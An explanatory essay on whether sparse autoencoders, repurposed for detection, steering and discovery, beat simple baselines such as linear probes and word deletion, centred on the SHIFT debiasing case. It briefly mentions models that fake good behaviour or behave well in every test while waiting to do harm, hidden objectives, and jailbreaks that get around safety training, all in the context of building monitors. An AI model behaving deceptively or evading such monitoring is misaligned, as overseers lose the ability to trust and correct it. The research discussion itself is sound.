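# Testing repurposed alignment methods against simple baselines

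## Sparse autoencoders and the search for a new use

Alignment methods are techniques for making an AI system behave as people intend, or for checking whether it does. Researchers usually build such a method for one job. When it does that job poorly, its supporters often propose a different one. Others then have to work out whether the method does the new job well, or whether a simpler tool, called a baseline, would do just as well.

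Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have been repurposed more than once. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, took them up in 2023 in the hope of listing the concepts a language model uses. Within two years they were testing SAEs as detectors and steering tools, and some now recommend SAEs mainly for finding patterns in text that nobody had specified beforehand.

### Reading and changing a model's activations

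A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector $x$ of $D$ numbers, called activations. In Pythia-70M, a small model that researchers often use, $D$ is 512 for the main stream of information between layers. Activations are easy to record but hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's article *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers can record, silence or stimulate any neuron, yet one neuron in a small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

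Where a researcher already knows what to look for, the usual tool is a linear probe. The researcher collects texts that have some property, say an angry tone, and texts that lack it, records the activations for each, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

comes out near 1 for the angry texts and near 0 for the rest. (The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) Running a probe costs next to nothing beside running the model. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point to two weaknesses. Somebody has to define the property sharply enough to label data for it, so a probe cannot turn up anything its builder was not already looking for. A probe also detects only correlation, and may latch on to activations that the model never uses in producing its answer.

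Steering uses a direction of the same kind to change what the model writes. The simplest recipe is the difference between class means. The researcher averages the activations over texts with the property, averages them over texts without it, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{x}_{+} - \bar{x}_{-}$$

While the model runs, the researcher replaces $x$ with $x + \alpha v$ at some layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If $\alpha$ is too small, the change has no effect, and if it is too large, the model produces garbled text.

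Prompting needs no access to activations. A researcher can detect anger by asking a language model whether a text is angry, and produce it by telling the model to write angrily.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

All of these methods start from a property that somebody has named, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. It is motivated by a hypothesis about why single neurons respond to a mix of unrelated concepts, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) call superposition in *Towards Monosemanticity*. On this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of neurons. These directions overlap, and the scheme works only because few concepts are present at once. If that is right, it should be possible to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

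The autoencoder that attempts this is a small network with a single hidden layer of $M$ units, where $M$ is usually larger than $D$. These units are the latents (many papers call them features). An encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder rebuilds the original vector from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

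ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, so $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of these directions. For a French court ruling, the sum might contain one direction for French, one for legal language and a few dozen others, with every remaining latent at zero.

Training pushes the rebuilt vector towards the original by minimising the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$. On its own that would let the network spread the work over thousands of latents at once, so researchers add a pressure towards few. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this with an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values times a constant:

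$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The penalty removes weak latents, as intended, but it also understates strong ones. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 and overlaps with no other active direction, and the activation extends a distance $a$ along it. The loss is then smallest when the latent's value $z$ is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a signal of 0.4 becomes 0 and a signal of 5 becomes 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues also had to fix the length of every direction, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by making its directions longer and its latents smaller.

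The other common design drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big)$$

In a TopK autoencoder, the researcher sets the number of active latents, $k$, directly, but the same limit then applies to simple and complicated inputs. The choice of $k$ can matter a great deal. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known directions. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them at $k = 20$ and 23.4% at $k = 50$. Researchers can't make the same check on a real language model because they don't know its true directions.

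Training a sparse autoencoder produces a large set of unlabelled directions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. That is too many latents to label by hand, so a language model does it. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues borrowed from OpenAI, GPT-4 reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of what they share. A language model then uses only that description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

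The descriptions sound more reliable than their scores show them to be. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, the one labelled "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, one for legal terms and case references scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means the label had no predictive value. Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with raw neurons, random directions and two older statistical decompositions, principal and independent component analysis. The latents scored far higher in early layers, about the same as independent component analysis by layer 4, and hardly better than the alternatives in the final layer. These scores measured how well a language model could describe a latent. Researchers took about another year to press the separate question of whether the descriptions help anyone do anything.

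### What the method was for, and what went wrong

The original aims were ambitious. Cunningham and colleagues wrote of "enumerative safety", the hope of listing all of a model's features and searching the list for dangerous ones. Bricken and colleagues wanted a decomposition that would let people say when each latent is active and how it affects later computation, and whose latents would together account for a good part of what the layer does. With this, they expected to be able to monitor a network for a particular feature and change the network's behaviour predictably by turning features up or down.

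In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders, previously used on a toy model, to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. In a blog post the day the paper appeared, the programmer Willison (2024) described millions of understandable features, including one for sycophantic praise. Other features concerned deception, power-seeking and bioweapons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues urge caution about these in the abstract, because knowing about lies differs from being capable of lying, and both differ from actually lying.

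By then the faults of sparse autoencoders were becoming clear, and one was that their latents are imprecise. Bricken and colleagues' showpiece was a latent for Arabic script, which is very good by the standards of neurons. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 98% when the latent is strongly active and 25% when it is barely active. In several random examples, the latent was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic latent was active. Bricken and colleagues say they picked examples that were easy to analyse.

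In feature absorption, a specific latent takes in information that a more general latent should represent. Suppose one latent stands for words that begin with "e" and another for elephants. Both should be active on the word "elephant", but training rewards using fewer latents, so the elephant latent's direction can take in the "begins with e" information while the general latent stays at zero. The general latent then means "begins with e, except elephant", but its label leaves out the exception. An inactive latent is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent, which is a problem when sparse autoencoders are used for monitoring.

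Some concepts are missing altogether. Kissane and others, cited by Sharkey and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally have no good latent for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chat-formatted data do. An SAE's latents therefore depend partly on its training data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are the model's own basic units. SAEs also lose information when they reconstruct activations. When researchers at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's real activations with the output of a 16-million-latent autoencoder, the model's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

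Better training may fix some of these problems. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team said they were pessimistic that it would fix all of them. They doubted whether a canonical set of "true concepts" exists.

### From a full list to a finding tool

The first change of purpose was gradual. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge and released a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer, which made steering look like a use in its own right. The same year, Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make a model forget selected knowledge by suppressing latents.

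Smith and colleagues reasoned that debugging a strange failure, or catching a model that is faking good behaviour, may not require finding all of the model's true features, and that a decent approximation could be enough. But if SAEs were going to be useful for such ambitious goals later, they should already be useful on what the team called a downstream task, one whose goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability. The team tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, found that linear probes did better, and announced that they would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Other groups reported disappointing results on detection and steering at about the same time.

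The DeepMind team still liked SAEs for exploratory work on mysterious failures, and counted generating hypotheses about text datasets among the "signs of life". In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are most valuable for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance, even if they are weaker at acting on known concepts. They do not rule out detection and steering, where they see newer and better results. Lamsiyah and colleagues give rather similar advice in October 2026. They would start with a well-tuned probe for a known target, and would try plain activation directions for controlling output before using an autoencoder. They think an SAE becomes more attractive when a reusable vocabulary of fine-grained latents helps with discovery or with comparison across many questions, or when someone has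 demonstrated an advantage in precision or cost.

### Repurposing claims and the evidence for them

A repurposing claim is the claim that a method that fell short of its original aim is valuable for a different one. Both changes above have this form, though the first fits less neatly. Bricken and colleagues had already listed monitoring and steering in 2023 as things that an accurate decomposition would make possible. The new suggestion was that they could be possible without one. The move to discovery is a sharper break, because it involves conceding ground on detection and steering and asking for a different test. Applying SAEs somewhere new, such as to protein models, is not a repurposing claim, because it doesn't depend on their having failed at their original aim.

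Supporters of such a claim can offer evidence of quite different strengths, and much of the confusion about SAEs comes from treating them alike.

The weakest kind of evidence is an appealing example, such as the Golden Gate chatbot or a latent for sycophantic praise. Such an example shows that the method can work at least once, but not how often it works or how many duller cases the researchers passed over. Sharkey and colleagues add that people can find a plausible story for the texts that score highest on an arbitrary direction, so some of the example's appeal may come from the reader's interpretation.

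Checking that the output is true is better. Suppose an SAE suggests that headlines about protest attract more clicks. Peng and colleagues point out that a researcher can then label the headlines for protest directly, without the SAE, and test whether those headlines get more clicks. An unreliable latent does less damage in discovery than in a detector, because this check catches its mistakes. But the check doesn't show whether the SAE was needed. Smith and colleagues' latents exposed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in their data. The differences were real and the team removed them, but they thought they could plausibly have found them without SAEs, given more time.

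That leaves a win over an alternative, where the SAE outperforms another method on the same task. Sharkey and colleagues treat this as the highest standard for an interpretability tool and ask for fair comparisons with relevant baselines, on real tasks that are not cherry-picked. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence in a similar way in their survey. For a claim about prediction, a correlation on the training data is weak evidence, and a result on new data beside a relevant baseline is moderate. Stronger evidence also requires that the competing methods had matching supervision. For control of a model's output, a few selected successes are the weakest evidence and matched baselines are the strongest. Their table also covers descriptions of latents and claims about mechanism, but it has no row for discovery, although discovery is one of the uses for which the survey finds an SAE more compelling.

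## Why the new use must beat the best simple alternative

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has argued in detail that interpretability researchers should show their methods beating baselines that use no interpretability on downstream tasks. His argument is about interpretability research in general, but it applies even more strongly to repurposing claims. When researchers wanted SAEs to list every concept in a language model, nobody had another way of producing such a list, so even a poor one had some value. But people already had probes for detection and prompts for steering, so anyone who proposes an SAE for either job has to explain why people should switch.

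### Illusory and unimportant findings

One of Marks's two fears about interpretability findings is that a finding is an illusion. Adebayo and others reported in 2018 that a popular technique for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a classifier gives equally convincing pictures for an untrained network. Researchers now know to compare against an untrained network, but they designed many such checks after a method had fooled people. A new kind of claim may have no standard control that would expose an illusion.

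The other fear is that a finding is true but doesn't matter. Marks imagines that GPT-2, an early language model, has a numerical quirk that makes its internal vector for the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times too long. That observation could be correct and still be useless. Real cases are less clear-cut, because researchers hope that many small findings will add up to something large. Marks, who says he knows little about neuroscience, compares this with the idea of a truth serum. Neuroscientists have probably learned things relevant to this, but as far as he knows, nobody has used neuroscience to make a truth serum that works better than alcohol. It is hard to tell from the outside whether the field is a few discoveries away from a working serum or nowhere near one.

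His remedy for both problems is to use the finding for something. The goal should be one that other methods could also achieve, such as "Make this model more honest". "Find the circuit for this behaviour" is unsuitable because only an interpretability method could achieve it, which leaves no other kind of method to compare it with. An illusory finding should fail when people rely on it, and a finding that helps them solve a problem other methods can't is unlikely to be a triviality like the "tough luck" vector.

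Comparing a method with a simple baseline matters because a method can succeed at an easy task even if it only appears to explain the network. For example, a technique that only finds edges will pick out the bird in many photographs. Its success suggests that it reveals something about the network only if a plain edge detector fails at the same task.

### How fair the fight has to be

Marks distinguishes a fair fight from two harder kinds of demonstration. In a fair fight, the baselines get the same data and the same access to the model as the new method. Suppose a researcher makes a model more honest by using its activations and a dataset about honesty. The method must beat telling the model to be honest, putting some of the data in the prompt, and training the model further on the data (fine-tuning). In a no-holds-barred contest, the baselines may also use resources the new method didn't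 use, such as freshly collected data or examples written by a language model. A demonstration in the wild tackles a problem that arose on its own, so nobody can have set it up to suit the method.

Marks asks only that comparisons with baselines be fair, and he accepts toy tasks. He thinks these comparisons provide most of the evidence about whether a finding is real. Harder comparisons raise the question of which problems people will actually face, which he thinks conceptual arguments can partly answer.

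This seems right for judging a finding. A repurposing claim needs more, because it recommends a tool to people who can usually collect new data. If an SAE beats the alternatives only when they can't use new data, the recommendation applies only to people who can't collect any.

It is hard to give a tool and its baseline the same resources when testing whether the tool can reveal what a model won't say. According to *Pando*, a benchmark for such tools, many models built for these tests will give the answer away if asked. A researcher who questions a model and also reads its activations may then credit the activations with information that came from the questions. *Pando*'s developers trained language models to follow decision rules and asked an interpretability agent to predict the models' decisions on new cases. To address the problem, they trained some models with a faithful explanation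 of the rule, some with a false explanation and some with only yes-or-no answers, and they compare each tool with a baseline that sees the same questions and answers.

### SHIFT and the deleted pronouns

Marks had tried to meet his own standard in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which proposed SHIFT, a method that uses SAEs to stop a classifier from relying on the wrong clue. The team tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, where the task was to tell professors from nurses. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that learned only gender would score 100% in training and 50% on the test.

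The researchers limited themselves to the labelled training biographies, the language model and ordinary unlabelled text, with no biographies of male nurses or female professors. That rules out nearly all existing remedies, which need examples where the misleading clue points to the wrong answer. Marks gives a more realistic case of this restriction in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. Suppose every chest X-ray that shows pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another. A classifier can then succeed by recognising the hospital, and a researcher who wants better data might have to move sick patients between hospitals.

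SHIFT starts with a linear probe that serves as the classifier. Its loss $m$ is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct profession. The researchers want to know how much $m$ would change if they set a particular latent to zero. There are too many latents to try them all, so the researchers estimate the change from gradients. For a latent whose value is $a$,

$$m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x) \;\approx\; -a \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\alpha} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\alpha a}, \qquad \alpha \in \{0,\, 0.1,\, \ldots,\, 0.9\}$$

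The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the latent. It isn't constant, so the researchers averaged it over ten points between zero and $a$. They kept the latents with the largest estimated effects, 67 for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google. They then read the passages on which each latent was most active and judged whether it was relevant to the task. They rejected 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46, including latents that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They set the rejected latents to zero and retrained the classifier on the same one-sided biographies.

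The table gives the percentage of professions each method got right on the balanced test, overall and in whichever of the four groups it did worst. The last row comes from later work by Tim Hua.

| Method | Pythia-70M, overall | Pythia-70M, worst group | Gemma-2-2B, overall | Gemma-2-2B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random latents set to zero | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
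| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |
| Gendered words deleted (Hua) | 93.7 | 89.2 | not tested | not tested |

Marks and colleagues also measured how often the original classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which was 87.4% of the time for Pythia-70M. We can use this to calculate how heavily the classifier relied on gender. Let $A$ be its accuracy on biographies that fit the training pattern and $B$ its accuracy on those that break it. Accuracy on profession is $(A + B)/2$, and the match with gender is $(A + 100 - B)/2$. Solving these gives $A = 99.3\%$ and $B = 24.5\%$. After SHIFT with retraining, the match with gender was 52.0%, so $A$ was 95.1% and $B$ was 91.1%.

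The baseline in the paper was concept bottleneck probing, which trains a classifier only on how closely the model's representation of each biography matches a set of concept vectors. Marks says this was the only reasonable baseline his team could think of that worked under the rules. SHIFT with retraining beat it by 9.8 points on Pythia-70M and by 4.8 points on Gemma-2-2B. Without retraining, SHIFT scored 14.2 points below it on Gemma-2-2B.

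The researchers also set randomly chosen latents to zero, a control that the earlier version, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), lacked. Doing so had almost no effect on the classifier, so the choice of latents mattered. But this control can't show whether the task required latents at all.

In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, Hua tried a much cruder method. He deleted pronouns and gendered honorifics from the one-sided training biographies and trained a linear probe on the rest. The probe classified 93.7% of the balanced test set correctly, and 89.2% of the worst group, which is about what SHIFT achieves with retraining. With a different language model, he trained the probe on the vectors the model assigns to individual tokens before any layer processes them, and it still reached 92.7%.

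He also examined why SHIFT worked. Ten of the 55 rejected latents came from an SAE trained on those initial token vectors, so they could represent little beyond the presence of particular words. Setting only those ten to zero gave 85.6% overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Setting only the other 45 to zero gave 84% and 58.5%. Latents that detect words therefore seem to be enough for most of SHIFT's success on this task.

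The comparison between SHIFT and word deletion wasn't perfectly even. Hua's 93.7% comes from a probe on layer 1 of Pythia-70M, whereas Marks and colleagues used layer 4, where word deletion reached only 86.5%. Choosing the layer by its score on the balanced test would use labels that the task forbids. Word deletion also requires someone to know that gender is the problem, while SHIFT can expose a misleading clue that nobody had noticed. Marks mentions this advantage but calls it minor.

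In his reply to Hua, Marks concedes the main point but separates whether a method works as intended from whether it outperforms other methods. SHIFT worked as intended, since setting the latents to zero removed enough information about gender to change what the classifier learned. Marks also warns against defending SHIFT by arguing that word deletion would obviously fail on other tasks while nothing suggests that SHIFT would. If SHIFT succeeded here because it amounted to deleting words, it may fail wherever deleting words fails. He sees only very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally, and proposes comparing the two methods on other tasks, perhaps one with Amazon reviews.

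SHIFT's accuracy was still 93.1% after Hua published his result, but that figure became much weaker evidence for SAEs once there was a better baseline. Marks concludes that a method has to beat the best baseline that exists, not just the best one its inventors know of. Nobody can be sure of having found the best baseline, so any win is provisional, and it deserves more trust after people with no stake in the method have tried and failed to match it.

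Hua thinks his results show that Bias in Bios is too simple to test SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. He would be convinced if someone used SHIFT to build a better deception detector, for example, because deception is harder to spot from individual words. He also wants any improvement to be large enough to justify the cost and complexity of training SAEs.

### What a strong baseline teaches

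When a simple baseline matches an SAE, Marks thinks people should consider two conclusions. The task may have been easier than it looked, so success at it is weaker evidence about SAEs than people had believed. Or interpretability as a whole may be needed less often than they had believed, because ordinary methods can do more.

What a strong baseline result implies depends on the baseline. Marks and others ran an exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective, and searching the training data by meaning worked well. He takes this almost entirely as a sign that interpretability is needed less often, because training data are easier to understand by other means than researchers had realised. In another case, linear probes could find misleading correlations in data, as SAEs had done. Here he mostly gives probes the credit that SAEs had received, because a probe used that way is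 arguably an interpretability technique.

This makes it important to decide what counts as interpretability. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks defines it as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. A linear probe reads activations, but using only its yes-or-no output doesn't require understanding that computation, so Marks counts such a probe as a baseline from outside interpretability. But a researcher who inspects the same probe's direction to learn what the model represents is doing interpretability.

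Marks's definition changes how to interpret the finding that probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests. The DeepMind team had treated this result partly as evidence against SAEs, but Marks replied that the experiment hardly tested whether SAEs break activations down well. He thought it mainly tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, so even a perfect SAE might not help. He would attribute the failure to interpretability in general rather than to SAEs, and he had seen little reason to expect interpretability to help in this setting.

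A member of the DeepMind team answered that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close to the baseline, but a large gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts. He also said that this experiment was only one reason the team changed its mind, since SAEs had done poorly on other practical tasks and the list of their known flaws was growing.

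The disagreement is partly about which tasks to choose. Marks's rule of thumb is that if people can observe a problem in a model's behaviour, they can usually fix it with ordinary machine learning. He therefore expects interpretability to do worse than ordinary machine learning at building an accurate classifier when good training data is available, and at steering a model when there are examples of the desired behaviour. He would look for tasks where something prevents people from getting the right data or judging the outputs, such as telling a well-intentioned model from one that behaves identically in every available test while waiting for an opportunity to do harm.

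Marks argued that interpretability is valuable mostly for overseeing a model's thinking without data that isolate that thinking. A commenter didn't expect such data to be unavailable in practice, provided that people put as much effort into creating them as they would otherwise have put into interpretability. Hua's result doesn't settle this question. Marks thinks the result weakens his confidence in SHIFT but doesn't undermine his conceptual argument. The commenter's doubt bears directly on that argument, because a researcher who can have a language model write biographies of male nurses has little need for SHIFT.

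### How much evidence a win provides

A small calculation shows why a win over a strong baseline is worth so much more than a demonstration without one. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that an SAE gives a real advantage at some new job, and suppose that a sceptical reader starts by giving it a probability of 0.2. After seeing evidence $E$, the reader should revise this by Bayes' rule:

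$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.2 \, P(E \mid H)}{0.2 \, P(E \mid H) + 0.8 \, P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose $E$ is an impressive demonstration with no baseline. The reader thinks $E$ would appear with probability 0.9 if the SAE has a real advantage, and with probability 0.6 if it has none, because determined researchers can usually find something impressive to show. Seeing $E$ then raises the reader's probability that the advantage is real only from 0.2 to $0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48)$, or about 0.27.

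Now suppose $E$ is a win over a strong baseline. Such wins are hard to get, so the reader gives $E$ a probability of 0.5 if the advantage is real and only 0.05 if it isn't. The revised probability that the advantage is real is $0.10 / (0.10 + 0.04)$, or about 0.71. A win is less likely than a demonstration in either case, but it is ten times as likely if the advantage is real as if it isn't, while a demonstration is only 1.5 times as likely.

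With the same numbers, a reader who sees the SAE lose should go from 0.2 to $0.10 / (0.10 + 0.76)$, or about 0.12. A single loss is therefore much weaker evidence than a single win. If a baseline turns out to be weak, as the concept bottleneck did, the 0.05 was too low. If a useless SAE would have beaten that baseline a third of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability after a win falls to 0.27.

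Choosing the task to suit the method has a similar effect. Suppose the researchers try 20 unrelated tasks and report only the best result. A useless SAE that wins each one with probability 0.05 will win at least one with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 0.64, while a useful one is almost certain to win at least one. A reader who knows about the other 19 tasks should put the probability that the SAE is useful at about 0.28, barely higher than after the demonstration. This is a particular danger for repurposed methods, because their supporters are looking for a job that the method can do. Marks admits that it is odd to start from a set of tools and ask which problems suit them. That is a reasonable way to generate ideas, but once supporters find a winning task, they should test the method on another task of the same kind.

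### Related rules

Other researchers had asked for something similar before the disappointing results of 2025. Stephen Casper said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that interpretability research on AI safety had focused too much on basic understanding, and that engineering uses would show whether the field was making progress. In a dialogue from December 2023, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant wanted every research approach to have either some contact with reality or a clear argument for why it would eventually be useful. He thought the easiest form of contact was to be useful for some task and get better at it over time. Marks's demand is stricter than either of these, because a method can get better at a task for years and still be worse than a simple alternative.

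The DeepMind interpretability team's version, called method minimalism, is to begin with the simplest method that might work and use a more complicated one only if it fails. In the exchange with Marks, a member of the team had already recommended trying strong baselines on every new project and getting excited only about problems that seem hard to solve with them. Marks's rule mainly tests a finished method, whereas method minimalism affects the order of work, so a team may never build the SAE if a prompt solves the problem first.

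In 2026, a group of researchers proposed actionability as a standard for the field, defining it in a companion post to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) as the extent to which insights enable concrete decisions and interventions. They accept that exploratory work has value and don't require every project to lead to action immediately. One of their reasons for the standard is close to Marks's: acting on a finding gives evidence that it reflects the model's real behaviour and isn't an artefact of the analysis. But a method can meet this standard without beating a simpler alternative. For example, someone could use SHIFT to repair a profession classifier, which is a concrete intervention, without noticing that deleting pronouns would have been enough.

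### Objections

Some researchers don't think interpretability has to be useful for a particular task. In the discussion of *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, a commenter objected that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. He asked how anyone could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, or how Galileo could have justified astronomy on practical grounds. Interpretability seemed to him the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and he thought that was reason enough to pursue it.

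Marks imagines a conversation between Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Labs, and the head of AT&T, who was paying for it. Marks thinks Shannon should name a problem, even a toy one, that nobody else can solve, rather than say that the theory is interesting or that it helps with problems in information theory. A reader replied that information theory later became useful far from its original field, and that its elegance was the best predictor of this. The response was that successful applications are stronger evidence than elegance, since plenty of elegant mathematics has no use.

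The objection is a good defence of basic research, but it doesn't defend a repurposing claim, because a person who recommends SAEs for finding patterns in text has already said what they are useful for. If the new purpose is understanding, that can be compared with a baseline too, because a person who understands a model should be better at predicting what it will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including an SAE, all chosen because they had helped in earlier exercises with specially trained models. The agents with tools did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

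A more practical objection is that new methods need time to develop, and a mature baseline will usually beat them early on. This is partly right. Judging by the calculation above, one loss should lower a reader's confidence only modestly, and a method may improve. A member of the DeepMind team also thought it plausible that ordinary methods, though they can answer many questions about why today's models behave as they do, may not be enough for future models. These are reasons to continue research on SAEs, but not to recommend using them now.

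The argument that a method is still young also gets weaker as the field invests more in it, and another commenter in the same exchange judged that SAEs were underperforming given that investment. Marks takes the stricter view that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. That is a bet about how the technology will develop, and someone who believes that only a complete and accurate account of a model will be valuable has no reason to accept it.

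Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 essay, raises the concern that researchers who pursue both understanding and better scores will end up pursuing only scores. Its example is a paper on natural-language autoencoders, which are models trained to describe an activation in words. According to the paper's limitations section, the part that produces the descriptions is a black box, so nobody can tell which aspect of the activation led to a given description. Such a tool could do well on a benchmark while explaining very little.

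The DeepMind team's approach offers a partial answer. According to *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the approach, a focused project begins with a "North Star", the larger goal that makes the work worth doing, and then uses proxy tasks to track progress towards it. The approach also allows projects that start from curiosity. Keeping the larger goal in mind may stop people from chasing a meaningless score, but this isn't guaranteed. SHIFT's score on the biographies accurately measured performance on a task that turned out to reveal little about the method. Hua discovered this by adding a baseline, so of the two safeguards, looking for a better baseline at least has a case where it worked.

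The same essay complains that comparisons with black-box baselines are lopsided, because interpretability work bears the extra cost of using a model's internals and the baselines don't. If the question is which tool to use, that is how it should be, because the user pays the cost as well. There is one real unfairness, however. Marks and colleagues point out that training SAEs takes a large amount of computing once, after which people can reuse them. Let $F$ be that initial cost, $c_s$ the further cost of using the SAE on one task, and $c_b$ the cost of the baseline on one task. If the two do equally well, the SAE is cheaper after $n$ tasks when

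$$F + n c_s < n c_b, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > \frac{F}{c_b - c_s}$$

Reusing an SAE across many tasks can make up for the compute spent training it only if the SAE uses less compute per task than the baseline. A probe or a word filter takes almost no compute to run, so reuse won't help an SAE compete with those. Reuse might help against a baseline that needs a large language model to read every document, and supporters who rely on this argument should say how many tasks they expect the SAE to be used for.

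Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, defends interpretability research against people who would dismiss it. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he worries about the harm of steering people away from topics that turn out to be significant, and thinks it wiser to judge individual claims than to dismiss whole areas. He makes a related point in *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to a song about the field's troubles. Researchers who work on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, also faced reports that supposed breakthroughs came from contaminated data. He writes that they carried on and made progress without declaring a crisis.

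Potts may well be right that interpretability researchers are harder on themselves than their colleagues are. But requiring a method to beat a baseline follows his recommendation, since it judges one method at one job rather than the whole field. An SAE that loses to a probe at detecting harmful requests may still be the best tool for something else. Potts also acknowledges in his notes that SAEs did worse than simple baselines on a benchmark.

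Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, uses decision theory to measure the value of information by how much it improves someone's decisions. On this view, judging an explanation requires naming the decision it is for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer deciding whether to release a model's answers is right 80% of the time unaided, 89% with a language model's summary and 90% with descriptions from an SAE. The SAE descriptions improve accuracy by ten percentage points over no help, but by only one point over the summary.

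Decision theory also explains why the comparison needs realistic users. An SAE computes its latents from the model's activations, so the latents contain no information that the activations lack. A perfect reasoner who already had the activations would gain nothing from the SAE. The SAE can help only people or programs with limited time and ability, by putting the information in a form they can use. How much it helps them depends on what else they could have used, so researchers have to measure the benefit separately for each job.

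## Detecting harmful requests: SAE probes against linear probes

A company that runs a chatbot wants to know when a user asks for help with something harmful. The baseline for an SAE on this task is a linear probe on the chatbot's activations.

Researchers call an ordinary linear probe dense because it reads every number in the activation vector. An SAE probe is a classifier that reads latents instead. Most of the studies below use Gemma 2 9B, a Google model whose activation vectors have 3,584 numbers. Smith and colleagues hoped SAE probes would beat dense probes on an out-of-distribution test, where the data differ in kind from the training data. They did not expect SAE probes to win on data that resemble the training data. Out-of-distribution tests matter for monitoring because users keep inventing new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

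### Why a sparse probe might generalise better

A probe should learn the true signal, which holds on all kinds of data. It can also learn noise, meaning accidents of the particular training examples, though enough data fixes this. Or it can learn spurious correlations, which hold throughout the original kind of data but break elsewhere. Suppose some of the harmless training prompts are questions and all the harmful ones are instructions. A probe can then score well by detecting question marks, but it will misclassify harmful questions.

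A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can exploit faint cues like this. Smith and colleagues guessed that a probe with only a few latents would be less able to do so. They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of ideas such as danger, violence and profanity, and that the SAE would represent each idea with its own latent or small cluster of latents.

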